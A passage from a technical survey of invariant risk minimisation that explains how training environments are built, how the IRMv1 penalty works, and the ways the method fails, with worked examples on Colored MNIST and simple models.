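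Their results also show how much the choice of environments matters. When they built two environments by hand, with colour matching the label 10% of the time in one and 90% in the other, IRM scored about 73%, matching a model trained on grey images. But this is a favourable test, because the first environment has the same relation between colour and label as the test set.

### Generating environments for graphs

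Similar problems arise with graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms joined by bonds. The aim is to find the part of each graph that determines the label. Some methods create new environments by joining the supposedly causal part of one graph to the rest of another and keeping the first graph's label.

*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the model has confused the causal part with the spurious part, training on the new graphs reinforces the mistake. Suppose the causal part matches the label 75% of the time and the spurious part 85%. In the new graphs, the spurious part still matches 85% of the time, but the causal part matches only 50%, no better than chance.

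Chen and colleagues prove that neither generating nor inferring environments can work in general without further assumptions, and they propose two. *Variation sufficiency* requires that each spurious part's relation to the label changes between at least two training environments, while the causal part's relation stays the same. *Variation consistency* requires that the same part, causal or spurious, always has the stronger correlation with the label.

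They are wrong to say that the second assumption resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample. In process A, the spurious feature is stronger in both environments (80% and 90%, against 75% for the causal feature). In process B, the causal feature is stronger in both (85%, against 80% and 70% for the spurious feature). Both processes satisfy both assumptions and still produce the same pooled data.

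Chen and colleagues' own method, GALA, therefore also trains a helper model. It separates the graphs that the helper classifies correctly from those it gets wrong, then looks for the part that graphs with the same label share across the two groups. The proof assumes that the spurious parts differ between the groups, so GALA depends on its helper much as EIIL depends on its reference model. GALA worked well when this assumption was reasonable. In a three-class test where the spurious part was the stronger predictor, it scored 72.5%, compared with 42.7% for ERM, 39.0% for a method that recombines graphs and 34.8% for one that infers environments.

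### How much the environments must differ

Even correctly marked environments may be too similar to separate causal from spurious features. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much environments differ with a *separation parameter*, γ. Among examples with the same causal features x, let Δⱼ(x) be the largest gap between any two environments in the average value of spurious feature j. Then γ is the square root of the expected value of maxⱼ Δⱼ(x)². If the gaps do not depend on x, γ is the largest gap for any spurious feature.

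Their main results concern a linear model in which the causal features and noise determine the label, and each spurious feature is a multiple of the label with noise added. Only the multiples change between environments. If the multiples are the same everywhere, γ is zero and the environments are identical, so every representation passes the invariance test, even with unlimited data.

When γ is above zero, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

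k(d − k) / (|E| γ²),

where d is the number of input dimensions, k the number of causal dimensions and |E| the number of environments. Well below this threshold, no method can guarantee a small error. Well above it, the squared error can shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples per environment. If 1,000 examples per environment are enough when γ is 0.4, then 16,000 are needed when γ is 0.1. Doubling the number of environments without increasing γ halves the number needed in each but leaves the total unchanged.

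The formula also requires the environments to vary in every spurious direction, which takes at least d − k + 1 environments. The simulations typically used four environments and 16 spurious dimensions, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. Their results are still broadly consistent with the theorem, since raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of causal features found from 20%, the rate expected from random selection, to 100%.

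Zhou and colleagues also report accuracy on shifted test data for a version of Colored MNIST with γ set to 0.4:

| Training images | ERM | IRM | Colour actively suppressed | Grey images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0% | 72.0% | 74.5% | 82.0% |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 91.5% | 93.0% |

These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Most exceed 75%, the highest accuracy possible from the digit alone in the standard version, so this version probably has less label noise. As the data grew, the gap to the grey-image model fell from 10 points to 2 for IRM and from 13 to 3 for ERM, so most of the improvement is not specific to invariant learning.

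In the test of diversity with 2,000 images, raising γ, which controls how much the environments differ, from 0 to 0.8 increased IRM's worst-group accuracy from 61% to 84%. ERM's also rose, from 54% to 76%. ERM does not use environment labels, so changing γ probably also weakened the overall link between colour and label. Diversity also can't explain IRM's lead at γ = 0, because the environments are identical there and IRM has no differences to use.

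### When the answer exists but is too hard to compute

The problem may remain impractical to solve even with enough data and sufficiently different environments. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which an exhaustive search would find the causal direction from a moderate number of examples, but no *polynomial-time* algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) could. The result holds even with two environments. It assumes that a certain problem of finding a few relevant variables among many is hard on average, which related results in complexity theory motivate but do not prove.

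In the construction, the label depends on one hidden combination of a few inputs, and a single extra feature has a relation to the label that changes between environments. The extra feature is easy to detect, but the hidden combination is hard to find and would be just as hard to find without the spurious feature. The theorem therefore shows that invariant learning can be hard because ordinary feature discovery is hard, not that comparing environments is itself hard. In separate simulations, the best fast method tested needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search, but a better fast method could narrow that gap.

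### A diagnostic for diversity

Calculating γ requires knowing which features are spurious, so Zhou and colleagues suggest a substitute that anyone with marked environments can calculate. For each feature, they subtract its lowest correlation with the label in any environment from its highest. The diagnostic is the median of these differences across features.

For Colored MNIST, we can calculate it exactly. When two balanced binary variables match with probability p, their correlation is 2p − 1.

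| Feature | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Colour | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The median of 0 and 0.2 is 0.1. Adding another stable feature makes the ranges 0, 0 and 0.2, so the median falls to zero, although colour is as easy to expose as before. The opposite error is more dangerous, because the median can be high when most features vary, even if one spurious feature has the same correlation everywhere and goes undetected. The median can also miss combinations of features. If two spurious features always shift by the same amount, each has a large range, but the difference between them may not vary at all.

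A large range does not prove that a feature is spurious, either. In the earlier example of two hospitals, the symptom is a stable feature, but its correlation with the disease is 0.62 at hospital A and 0.77 at hospital B, a range of 0.15, because the disease is more common at B.

For images, Zhou and colleagues calculate the diagnostic from the features of a preliminary ERM model. On their Colored MNIST data, its value was 0.12 with γ = 0, where the environments are identical, and 0.45 with γ = 0.8. The value for identical environments was slightly higher than the 0.1 we calculated for the standard, informative ones, so a threshold chosen for one set of features may not suit another. The value also depends on which model supplies the features. During IRM training, it fell from 0.040 to 0.011 while worst-group accuracy rose from 71% to 84%, probably because the network was discarding colour.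 A low value can therefore mean either that the environments are too similar or that the model has already discarded the feature that distinguishes them.

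## Training with invariant risk minimisation

Given environments that differ enough, the next step is to search for features whose relation to the label stays the same in all of them. An early method tests sets of measured variables one at a time. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) replaces these tests with a penalty, so that a neural network can learn its own features from raw input.

### Testing every set of variables

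*Invariant causal prediction* is the method from Peters and colleagues that names as causes only the variables found in every set that passes a test of stability. For a given set of variables S, the faster of their two tests works as follows:

1. Fit one linear regression of the label on S to the pooled data, and compute the residuals, which are the actual labels minus the predicted ones.
2. In each environment, compare the mean and the variance of the residuals with those in all the other environments.
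3. Reject S if any difference is significant at a chosen level α, such as 0.05, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every variable it selects is a direct cause of the label. This is because the true set of causes passes its own test with probability at least 1 − α. When it passes, it is one of the sets the method intersects, so the intersection cannot contain any other variables.

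The guarantee covers only false causes, not missed ones, so a method that named no causes would also satisfy it. It also assumes that the causes produce the label in the same way in every environment. Peters and colleagues prove that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, the method can find all the causes if, for example, there is a separate intervention on every variable other than the label. One extra environment is also enough if the noise in all those variables changes at once.

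This procedure is impractical for images. With 20 variables there are about a million sets to test, and with the 784 pixels of a small grey image there are about 10²³⁶. Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the number of causes or screening the variables first, which reduces the number of tests. There is also no fixed set of pixels that is the causal feature, because a digit's shape depends on many pixels jointly, and which pixels form it changes when the digit moves.

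The method also fails on the three-variable example from the first section, in which X₁ causes Y, Y causes X₂ and the noise variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The correct regression uses X₁ alone, but its residuals have different variances in the two environments, so with enough data the test rejects the set {X₁}. It also rejects the other three sets of variables, so the method finds no cause. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a condition that holds despite such changes in noise and also works on features that a network has to learn.

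### The objective

IRM looks for a representation Φ on which one classifier w is optimal in every training environment. If Rᵉ is the expected error in environment e, the problem is to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every e.

Here w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w. Minimising the sum favours accurate prediction, and the constraint enforces invariance. With squared error or the usual classification loss, the best classifier depends only on the average label for each value of the features, so the constraint requires this average to be the same in every environment where that value occurs, though the noise around it may differ.

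Minimising the error in the worst environment would not have the same effect as invariant risk minimisation. Arjovsky and colleagues show that it is equivalent to minimising a weighted average of the environments' errors. In the three-variable example, minimising any such average gives X₂ a weight between 10/11 and 20/21, the best weights in the two environments.

The IRM problem is hard to solve directly because it has two levels. Each time the outer search changes Φ, the constraint requires a new search for the best classifier in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty, λ·D(w, Φ, e), where D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e and λ sets the penalty's weight.

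### Why the distance between classifiers is a bad penalty

An obvious choice for D, the squared distance between w and the best classifier for that environment, fails. To see why, let the representation be (X₁, cX₂), where c scales X₂, and let w be (1, 0), which uses only X₁. The ideal value of c is 0.

When c is small but not zero, the best classifier can undo the shrinking by giving the second feature a very large weight. The distance therefore grows without limit as c approaches 0, but is 0 at c = 0, so gradient descent would push c away from the right answer.

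The alternative that Arjovsky and colleagues propose avoids computing the best classifier. In linear regression, the best w satisfies the *normal equations*, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY]. Their penalty is the squared difference between the two sides. For the environment with noise variance 10, the two penalties are:

| c | Distance from the best classifier | Violation of the normal equations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
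| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |

The violation equals 100c², a smooth curve with its minimum at the right place. (Arjovsky and colleagues write that the distance approaches zero for large c. In this example it levels off at 0.83, but it still rewards a larger c.)

A network could still shrink the penalty without becoming more invariant, because halving every feature and doubling w leaves the predictions unchanged but makes the violation smaller. Fixing w in advance and training only Φ prevents this. In principle, it doesn't restrict which predictors the network can learn, because any invertible change to w can be made in Φ instead.

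For linear models, w can be the single number 1, with Φ producing the prediction itself. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a linear predictor is invariant for some representation exactly when slightly rescaling its output would not reduce the error in any environment.

### IRMv1 and one training step

The practical version, IRMv1, applies this test to any network and any convex loss:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ·(slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

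The slope shows whether the error in environment e would fall if all the network's outputs were slightly larger or smaller. If it is zero everywhere, w = 1 is the best multiplier in every environment. One training step looks like this:

```
for each training environment e:
    draw two separate random batches, A and B
    multiply the network's outputs by w = 1
    loss_e    = average loss over A and B
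    slope_A   = derivative of the loss on A with respect to w
    slope_B   = derivative of the loss on B with respect to w
    penalty_e = slope_A × slope_B
total = sum of all loss_e + λ × sum of all penalty_e
adjust the network's weights to reduce total
keep w at 1
```

The step uses two batches because squaring a noisy slope measured on one batch would overstate the penalty on average. Multiplying slopes measured on two independent batches gives the correct penalty on average. The update also has to differentiate the slopes with respect to the network's weights, which standard software does automatically.

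### What the penalty sees in the three-variable example

Recall that regression on both inputs gives different weights in the two environments, about (0.09, 0.91) and (0.05, 0.95), while regression on X₁ alone gives 1 in both. IRMv1 never computes these separate regressions, but it can detect the disagreement between them. The table compares three predictors, using squared error:

| Predictor | Error in each environment | Slope in each environment | Total penalty before multiplying by λ |
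|---|---|---|---|
| ERM: 0.06X₁ + 0.94X₂ | 0.92 and 0.96 | +0.59 and −0.59 | 0.69 |
| X₁ | 10 and 20 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 20 and 40 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The ERM predictor's outputs are slightly too large for the first environment and slightly too small for the second. In the pooled data the two slopes cancel, so ordinary training leaves the predictor unchanged. IRMv1 squares the slopes before adding them, so they no longer cancel.

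X₁ and the constant 0 are the only linear predictors with no penalty in either environment. The error term is lower for X₁, so two environments are enough to identify the cause here.

The ERM predictor has a total error of 1.9, while X₁ alone has 30, so the penalty weight λ must exceed about 41 before the IRMv1 objective is lower for X₁ than for the ERM solution. Even above that threshold, the predictor that minimises the objective still uses X₂. With λ = 1,000, its weights are about 0.92 on X₁ and 0.23 on X₂. With λ around 90,000, they are 0.99 and 0.06, and an intervention that set X₂ to a million would still shift the prediction by nearly 60,000. The weight on X₂ approaches zero only as λ goes to infinity.

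A very large λ makes training harder, because the penalty is not convex and is zero for a network that always outputs 0. The result can depend on the initial weights.

### The linear theorem

Invariance in the training environments is useful only if it extends to new ones. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it does in a linear setting, where the label is a fixed linear function of hidden causal variables Z₁ plus independent noise with mean zero. Other hidden variables, Z₂, may be correlated with Z₁ and the noise in any way. The model sees only X, a linear mixture of Z₁ and Z₂ from which a linear map can recover Z₁.

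Let X have d dimensions and let Φ be linear with rank r, meaning that it keeps r independent directions. If the training environments satisfy two conditions, then a predictor built on Φ that is invariant across them is invariant across all environments. The first condition is on their number, which must be more than

d − r + d/r.

The other condition is that the environments lie in what the paper calls *linear general position*. Suppose a predictor gives the wrong weights to X. In each environment, this error leaves a mismatch between the two sides of the normal equations, which is a d-dimensional vector. For Φ to look invariant, it must discard all of these vectors, but a representation of rank r can discard only d − r independent directions. General position means that, for every possible error, the mismatches span more than d − r directions, so Φ cannot discard them all.

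Arjovsky and colleagues also show that environments with randomly chosen covariances satisfy the position condition with probability one. But nobody draws real environments at random, and they may be too similar to expose a spurious feature.

The theorem also requires many environments. A linear representation that keeps 10 directions out of 784 pixels would need 853. Keeping more directions reduces the number, and Arjovsky and colleagues find this encouraging because such representations lose less information. They also call the theorem pessimistic. The three-variable example supports this, since the formula requires four environments when Φ keeps one direction, but two are enough.

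The paper has no such theorem for nonlinear networks. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to formulate a nonlinear version of general position but could not prove that it usually holds. They also left open whether some non-invariant predictors could satisfy the penalty and still have low error. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports such failures even in very simple problems. The next section covers these failures.

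### The original experiments

The first experiment enlarges the three-variable example. X₁ and X₂ each have 10 dimensions, and the data come from three training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues tested eight versions, which differ in whether a hidden confounder affects all the variables, whether the model receives the variables directly or only a mixture of them, and whether the environments change the noise in Y or in X₂.

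The data were synthetic, so the learned weights could be compared with the true ones. IRM estimated both causal and non-causal weights most accurately in all eight versions of the experiment, and in most it was orders of magnitude more accurate than ERM. Invariant causal prediction rejected most variables, so its errors were small on the non-causal weights and large on the causal ones. The theorem does not explain IRM's success, because it would require 13 environments for a representation that keeps 10 of the 20 dimensions, and the experiment used fewer.

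The second experiment used Colored MNIST. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, later repeated it while testing a method of their own. Both teams averaged over ten runs, and the table gives the standard deviation for test accuracy:

| Method | Training accuracy, 2019 | Test accuracy, 2019 | Test accuracy, 2020 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% ± 0.6 | 10.5% ± 0.7 |
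| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% ± 2.5 | 62.8% ± 9.6 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% ± 0.4 | 71.4% ± 0.7 |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% | 75% |

In the 2019 results, IRM's training accuracy was almost 17 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy was almost 50 points higher. Its test accuracy was still six points below that of the network trained without colour. ERM's training accuracy exceeded 85%, the highest accuracy possible on fresh data using both colour and digit, so the ERM network had probably memorised some of the label noise.

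Arjovsky and colleagues also checked invariance more directly by plotting, for each environment, how often the label was 1 at each value of the network's output. An invariant predictor would give the same curve in every environment. IRM's curves were closer together than ERM's but separated at extreme outputs, which they attributed to having few examples there. Anyone with labelled data from several environments can make this plot without knowing which features are causal, but it can reveal only differences present in those environments.

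The rerun's much larger spread suggests the result is sensitive to training details. Ahuja and colleagues used batches of 256 images. *DivIL* (2025), a later paper that reuses the tuned settings, lists a batch size of 25,000. Smaller batches make the slopes noisier, which may account for some of the spread.

### How the penalty weight was chosen

In the simulated experiment, Arjovsky and colleagues chose λ by validating on one of the three training environments, which needed no outside data. According to *DivIL*, the Colored MNIST settings instead came from a random search over 50 trials, which explains the odd λ of about 91,257. Ahuja and colleagues report that the original code applies this penalty only after 190 of roughly 500 steps. The delay probably lets the network learn some predictive features before the penalty can hold it near a constant output.

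The criterion for choosing among those trials matters more. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reports that Arjovsky and colleagues kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments, but set ERM's options arbitrarily. The later paper describes this as a significant advantage for IRM and instead compares the two methods over many random settings.

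*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) likewise calls tuning on test data a limitation, but it found that on this version of Colored MNIST, every method it considered worked only when tuned that way.

As the table shows, a network that uses colour scores higher on images like the training data, so validation on such images would favour it. The 66.9% therefore shows that IRMv1 can find a predictor based mainly on the digit, but not that someone without labelled test data could have recognised that predictor among the 50 candidates. The same problem affects comparisons of IRM with ERM on real images, which a later section discusses.

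### Environments without labels

IRM needs labels because its constraint concerns how well a classifier predicts them. *Unsupervised Representation Learning an Invariant Risk Minimization Perspective* (Norman and Meir, 2025) extends the idea to unlabelled data by redefining invariance to mean that the features have the same distribution in every environment. In the terms used earlier, this is marginal invariance, whereas IRM aims at sufficiency.

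The linear method, PICA, adapts principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. It first centres the data in each environment and computes the two covariance matrices, Σ₁ and Σ₂. It then selects the direction u with the greatest variance among those for which (Σ₁ − Σ₂)u = 0.

In the simulated example for PICA, a stable signal moves the data along (1, 1, 1). An unstable signal moves them along (1, 1, −1), with variance 10 in one environment and 2 in the other. PICA must choose a direction perpendicular to the unstable signal, and the best one is proportional to (1, 1, 2). This differs from the stable signal's direction because the two signals overlap and PICA has to discard the part they share. The projected data had the same distribution in both environments.

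For images, Norman and Meir use a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses an input into a few random variables and reconstructs the input from them. Their version, VIAE, divides those variables into an invariant part and an environmental part. All environments share the encoder that produces the invariant part, but each has its own encoder for the environmental part. A shared decoder reconstructs the input from both parts.

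They tested VIAE on two altered versions of MNIST. In SMNIST, a white square appears in the top-left corner in one environment and in the bottom-right corner in the other. In SCMNIST, the digits are red in one environment and green in the other. After training, they fitted simple linear classifiers, or *probes*, to each part:

| What the probe predicts, and from which part | SMNIST | SCMNIST | Chance |
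|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, from the invariant part | 84.5% | 83.2% | 10% |
| Digit, from the environmental part | 36.2% | 34.5% | 10% |
| Environment, from the invariant part | 55.6% | 58.3% | 50% |
| Environment, from the environmental part | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The invariant part retained most of the information about the digit and little about the environment, at least in a form that a linear probe can detect. The separation was incomplete, since the environmental part still predicted the digit correctly at more than three times the chance rate. The 100% scores are weak evidence because each environment has its own encoder, trained to centre its output on a different point. The output may therefore reveal the environment simply by showing which encoder produced it.

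VIAE can also move an image to another environment by keeping its invariant part and replacing the environmental one. Norman and Meir propose using this to solve the original problem. If every cow and camel were moved to the desert, the background would no longer help to tell them apart. For images from new environments, they average the outputs of the existing environmental encoders. This worked reasonably well when the white square appeared in a new corner, but failed on blue digits. Neither training environment contained blue, so the model had no information about how blue varies.

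These tests are easier than Colored MNIST in one important respect, because they contain no spurious correlation with the label to remove. The square and the colour identify the environment but give no information about the digit. In Colored MNIST, about half the images in each training environment are red, so colour has the same distribution in both, as does the digit. Only the relation between them differs. Colour agrees with the digit's class in 65% of images in one environment and 70% in the other. Without labels, a method can detect that change but cannot tell whether colour or the digit is the spurious feature.

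The new definition can also discard causal features, such as the symptom in the earlier example of two hospitals, which fails marginal invariance.

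## How invariant risk minimisation fails

A network trained with IRMv1 can still rely on spurious features, and the fault can lie in any of four places:

- *The principle*: the predictor meets IRM's original condition, that one classifier is optimal in every training environment, and still fails elsewhere.
- *The relaxation*: the original condition would exclude the predictor, but IRMv1's simpler test admits it.
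- *The optimisation*: a better solution exists, but training does not reach it.
- *The sample*: finite data make an unstable predictor look stable, or a stable one look unstable.

The remedies differ. A better optimiser, for instance, is no use when the best solution of the objective is itself wrong.

### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyse a simple model in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. The label y is 1 or −1. The causal features z_c are Gaussian with mean yμ_c, and the spurious features z_e are Gaussian with mean yμ_e. Only the mean and variance of the spurious features change with the environment. The network receives x = f(z_c, z_e), from which some function can recover both sets of features. Each environment provides unlimited data, so there is no sampling error.

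Suppose f is linear. If the number of environments, E, is greater than the number of spurious dimensions, d_e, then under mild conditions every useful linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the spurious features. If E is d_e or less and the centres μ_e are linearly independent, some representation that uses spurious features also satisfies the constraint and gives a lower training error than the best causal predictor. Even a perfect solution of the IRM problem then relies on spurious features, so the failure comes from the IRM principle itself. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that if the spurious features are strong enough, a predictor that uses only those features can satisfy the constraint and have a lower training error than the causal one.

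An experiment in Bae, Choi and Lee (2021), *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, shows how this happens. They added a second spurious feature to Colored MNIST, a small patch in one corner of the image. Colour matches the label 90% of the time in the first environment and 80% in the second, while the patch matches it 80% and then 90% of the time. At test, each matches only 10% of the time. Colour and patch are independent given the label, so we can calculate how often each combination occurs:

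| Which features match the label | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 72% | 72% | 1% |
| Colour only | 18% | 8% | 9% |
| Patch only | 8% | 18% | 9% |
| Neither | 2% | 2% | 81% |

Colour and patch are each unstable, but the *number* of them pointing to label 1 has the same relation to the label in both environments. When they agree, they match the label in 72 of 74 cases. A predictor that uses only this count, and guesses when the two disagree, is right 85% of the time in both environments, compared with 75% for the digit alone. Using the digit to settle disagreements raises this to 91.5%.

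ERM learns this combined predictor because colour and patch are equally reliable in the pooled data. The IRM penalty at ERM's solution is therefore zero, so increasing the penalty weight λ changes nothing. The predictor's expected test accuracy is 14.5%, and Bae and colleagues measured 13.4% for IRMv1. A third environment in which each feature matched the label 70% of the time would show that the combined predictor is not invariant, because two agreeing features would be right only 84% of the time there.

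### Predictors that change outside the training data

With a nonlinear network, even a large number of environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor as follows:

1. In the space of spurious features, draw balls around the centres of the training data, large enough to contain nearly all the examples.
2. Inside the balls, predict from the causal features only.
3. Outside them, predict from all the features, as ERM would.

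The share of training examples outside the balls is at most exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8), where d_e is the number of spurious dimensions and ε sets the size of the balls. With d_e = 500 and ε = 1.5, that is less than two in ten million. The penalty shrinks with the square of this share, so it is also almost zero. On the few examples outside the balls, using the spurious features lowers the training error, which can make this predictor look better than the causal one.

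In a new environment whose centre is far from all the training centres, nearly every example falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious correlations are also strongly reversed there, its error rate exceeds a bound slightly below 97.5%.

A penalty near zero is therefore not evidence of success. It means only that one multiplier is close to optimal in each training environment, on the kinds of input that occur there. The causal predictor meets this condition, but so do a constant output, the count of colour and patch, and a predictor that switches to spurious features on unfamiliar inputs.

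The theorem proves that the switching predictor exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. Kamath and colleagues also point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the network can identify which environment an input comes from. In Colored MNIST, every environment contains the same digits and colours in different proportions, so there is no unfamiliar region where the predictor could switch. The result is more worrying for hospitals whose scanners produce visibly different images.

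### Two-bit environments

The next failure comes from the relaxation. Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to two bits:

- Y, the label, is 1 or −1 with equal probability.
- X₁, the digit, equals Y, with its sign flipped with probability α, which is the same everywhere.
- X₂, the colour, equals Y, with its sign flipped with probability β, which varies by environment.

Let α be 0.1, and let β be 0.2 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other. The best predictor from the digit alone, under squared error, is 0.8X₁. It satisfies both the original IRM condition and the IRMv1 test. But 0.625X₁ + 0.331X₂ also passes the IRMv1 test, even though it uses colour. The table compares its outputs with the average label for the same inputs:

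| Input | Output | Average label, β = 0.2 | Average label, β = 0.25 | Average label at test, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1 | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 | 0 |
| X₁ = 1, X₂ = −1 | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 | 0.976 |

The original condition excludes this predictor because the same output corresponds to different average labels in the two environments. IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying all the outputs by a common factor would reduce the error. In both training environments, one output is too high and the other too low, and their effects on the slope of the error with respect to that factor cancel exactly, so the predictor passes.

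To see why, write the predictor as w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, and let a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β. With half the squared error as the loss, the slope is

w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ab − w₁a − w₂b.

If w₁ = 1/(2a), the two terms containing b cancel, so the slope is the same for every β. Choosing w₂² = 1/2 − 1/(4a²) then makes the slope zero. Adding more environments of this kind, even infinitely many, does not exclude the predictor.

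The IRMv1 objective selects the predictor that uses both digit and colour because its training losses are 0.15 and 0.17, while the digit-only predictor has a loss of 0.18 in both environments. At test, the selected predictor's loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the digit alone. Raising λ makes the result worse here because it moves the solution away from ERM and increases the weight on colour from 0.25 to 0.33.

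The extra solution exists only when (1 − 2α)² is greater than 1/2, which happens when the label noise α is below 0.1464 or above 0.8536. The standard Colored MNIST has label noise of 0.25, so the problem could not have appeared there. For logistic loss, the usual choice in classification, Kamath and colleagues found the same behaviour when α was below 0.077.

The practical damage is smaller than one would expect from the losses. In this model, the formulas for w₁ and w₂ always give the digit more weight than colour, so the predicted class matches the digit's and only the confidence is wrong. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images with these settings, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss.

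### Choosing between stable features

The original IRM objective can also select a poor predictor when several features are stable. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two features each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average label given either feature alone is 0.3 times that feature. The label's relation to the two features together changes between environments, so an invariant predictor can use only one of them.

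The second feature is zero more often in some environments than in others, and a zero gives no information about the label. If the feature is rarely zero in the training environments, IRM selects it. In a new environment where it is almost always zero, the predictor is barely better than a constant. Similarly, a medical test can be equally reliable everywhere but of little use at a hospital that seldom orders it. The fault is in IRM's principle, because a stable relation between a feature and the label does not guarantee that the predictor's error will be stable across environments.

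### Sampling error

Suppose the true label noise is 0.25 everywhere, but the measured rates in three environments are 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251. Errors of about half a percentage point are typical with 7,500 examples per environment. The best weights on the digit are then 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498, so the digit no longer looks exactly stable. When Kamath and colleagues enforced the IRMv1 constraint exactly on rates like these, the only predictor that satisfied it was the constant zero.

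A finite penalty allows small differences. On these noisy rates, IRMv1 behaved much as it did on exact ones while the penalty weight λ was small, then collapsed to zero as λ grew. The weight should therefore increase with the amount of data, but there is no established rule for how fast.

Too little data can also hide reliance on a spurious feature. When Bae and colleagues halved the training data in Colored MNIST from 25,000 to 12,500 images per environment, IRMv1's test accuracy fell from 66.9% to 58.5%. The penalty was close to zero at both sizes, so the drop could not be detected from it.

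### Conflict between the error and the penalty

The two parts of the IRMv1 objective, the training error and the penalty, often conflict. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) treats them as separate objectives. A solution is *Pareto optimal* if no other solution improves one objective without worsening another.

In the two-bit example, the digit-only predictor is not Pareto optimal, because the predictor that also uses colour has the same zero penalty and a lower training loss. No choice of λ can therefore make the digit-only predictor the best solution. Chen and colleagues add a third objective, V-REx, which is the variance of the losses across environments. This variance is zero for the digit-only predictor, which has a loss of 0.18 in both environments, but positive for the predictor that also uses colour. Chen and colleagues prove that in two-bit environments,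 requiring both penalties to be zero leaves only the predictors that the original IRM would accept.

Even when the right solution is Pareto optimal, minimising a fixed weighted sum of the objectives may not reach it if the trade-off curve is not convex. The second part of the remedy is therefore an optimiser that first trains with ERM, then adjusts the weights at every step to approach a chosen balance between the objectives. This balance was usually set to 1 for the error, 10¹⁰ for the IRMv1 penalty and 10¹² for the V-REx penalty.

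Chen and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST and on WILDS, a collection of datasets whose environments differ more realistically. The table includes two of the six WILDS datasets, CivilComments (online comments labelled for toxicity) and RxRx1 (microscope images of cells).

| Accuracy | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | Fixed sum of both penalties | Pareto IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 25% label noise | 17.1% | 67.3% | 68.6% | 65.8% | 69.2% |
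| Colored MNIST, 10% label noise | 73.3% | 76.8% | 82.9% | 81.6% | 83.7% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 56.0% | 66.3% | 64.9% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| RxRx1 | 29.9% | 8.2% | 7.5% | 28.7% | 28.8% |

On Colored MNIST with 10% label noise, V-REx alone provides most of the improvement over IRMv1, and the new optimiser adds less than a point. On RxRx1, IRMv1's accuracy is less than a third of ERM's, which shows how badly a penalty can interfere with learning. But the fixed sum of both penalties almost matches Pareto IRM there. Adding a second penalty would not normally fix a first one that is too strong, so differences in tuning probably explain much of the recovery.

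V-REx has its own weakness, because it assumes that a good predictor has the same error in every environment. In the earlier three-variable example, the correct predictor, X₁, has an error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so V-REx penalises it.

Training can also equalise the errors by raising the error in the better environment. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) shows this for a model trained in one context with reliable feedback and another with noisy feedback. If the errors are 0.1 and 0.3, raising the first to 0.2 cuts the variance from 0.01 to 0.0025, which lowers the whole objective whenever the penalty's weight is above about 7. The paper's remedy is to treat the error in the reliable context as a fixed reference when computing the penalty, so that the penalty does not reward raising it.

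A different optimisation problem arises at the start of training. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) analyses a small model in which the effective weight on a feature is the product of two trainable weights. If both are 0.01, the product is 0.0001. The training error changes roughly in proportion to that product, but the IRMv1 penalty changes in proportion to its square, 0.00000001. Unless λ is very large, the error term therefore has far more influence on which features the network learns first. V-REx has the same limitation when the environments start with equal errors.

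### Large networks

A network with enough parameters can memorise its training labels, which makes the penalty almost useless. Once every prediction matches its label, scaling the outputs cannot reduce the error, so the slope is zero in every environment, whatever features the network used.

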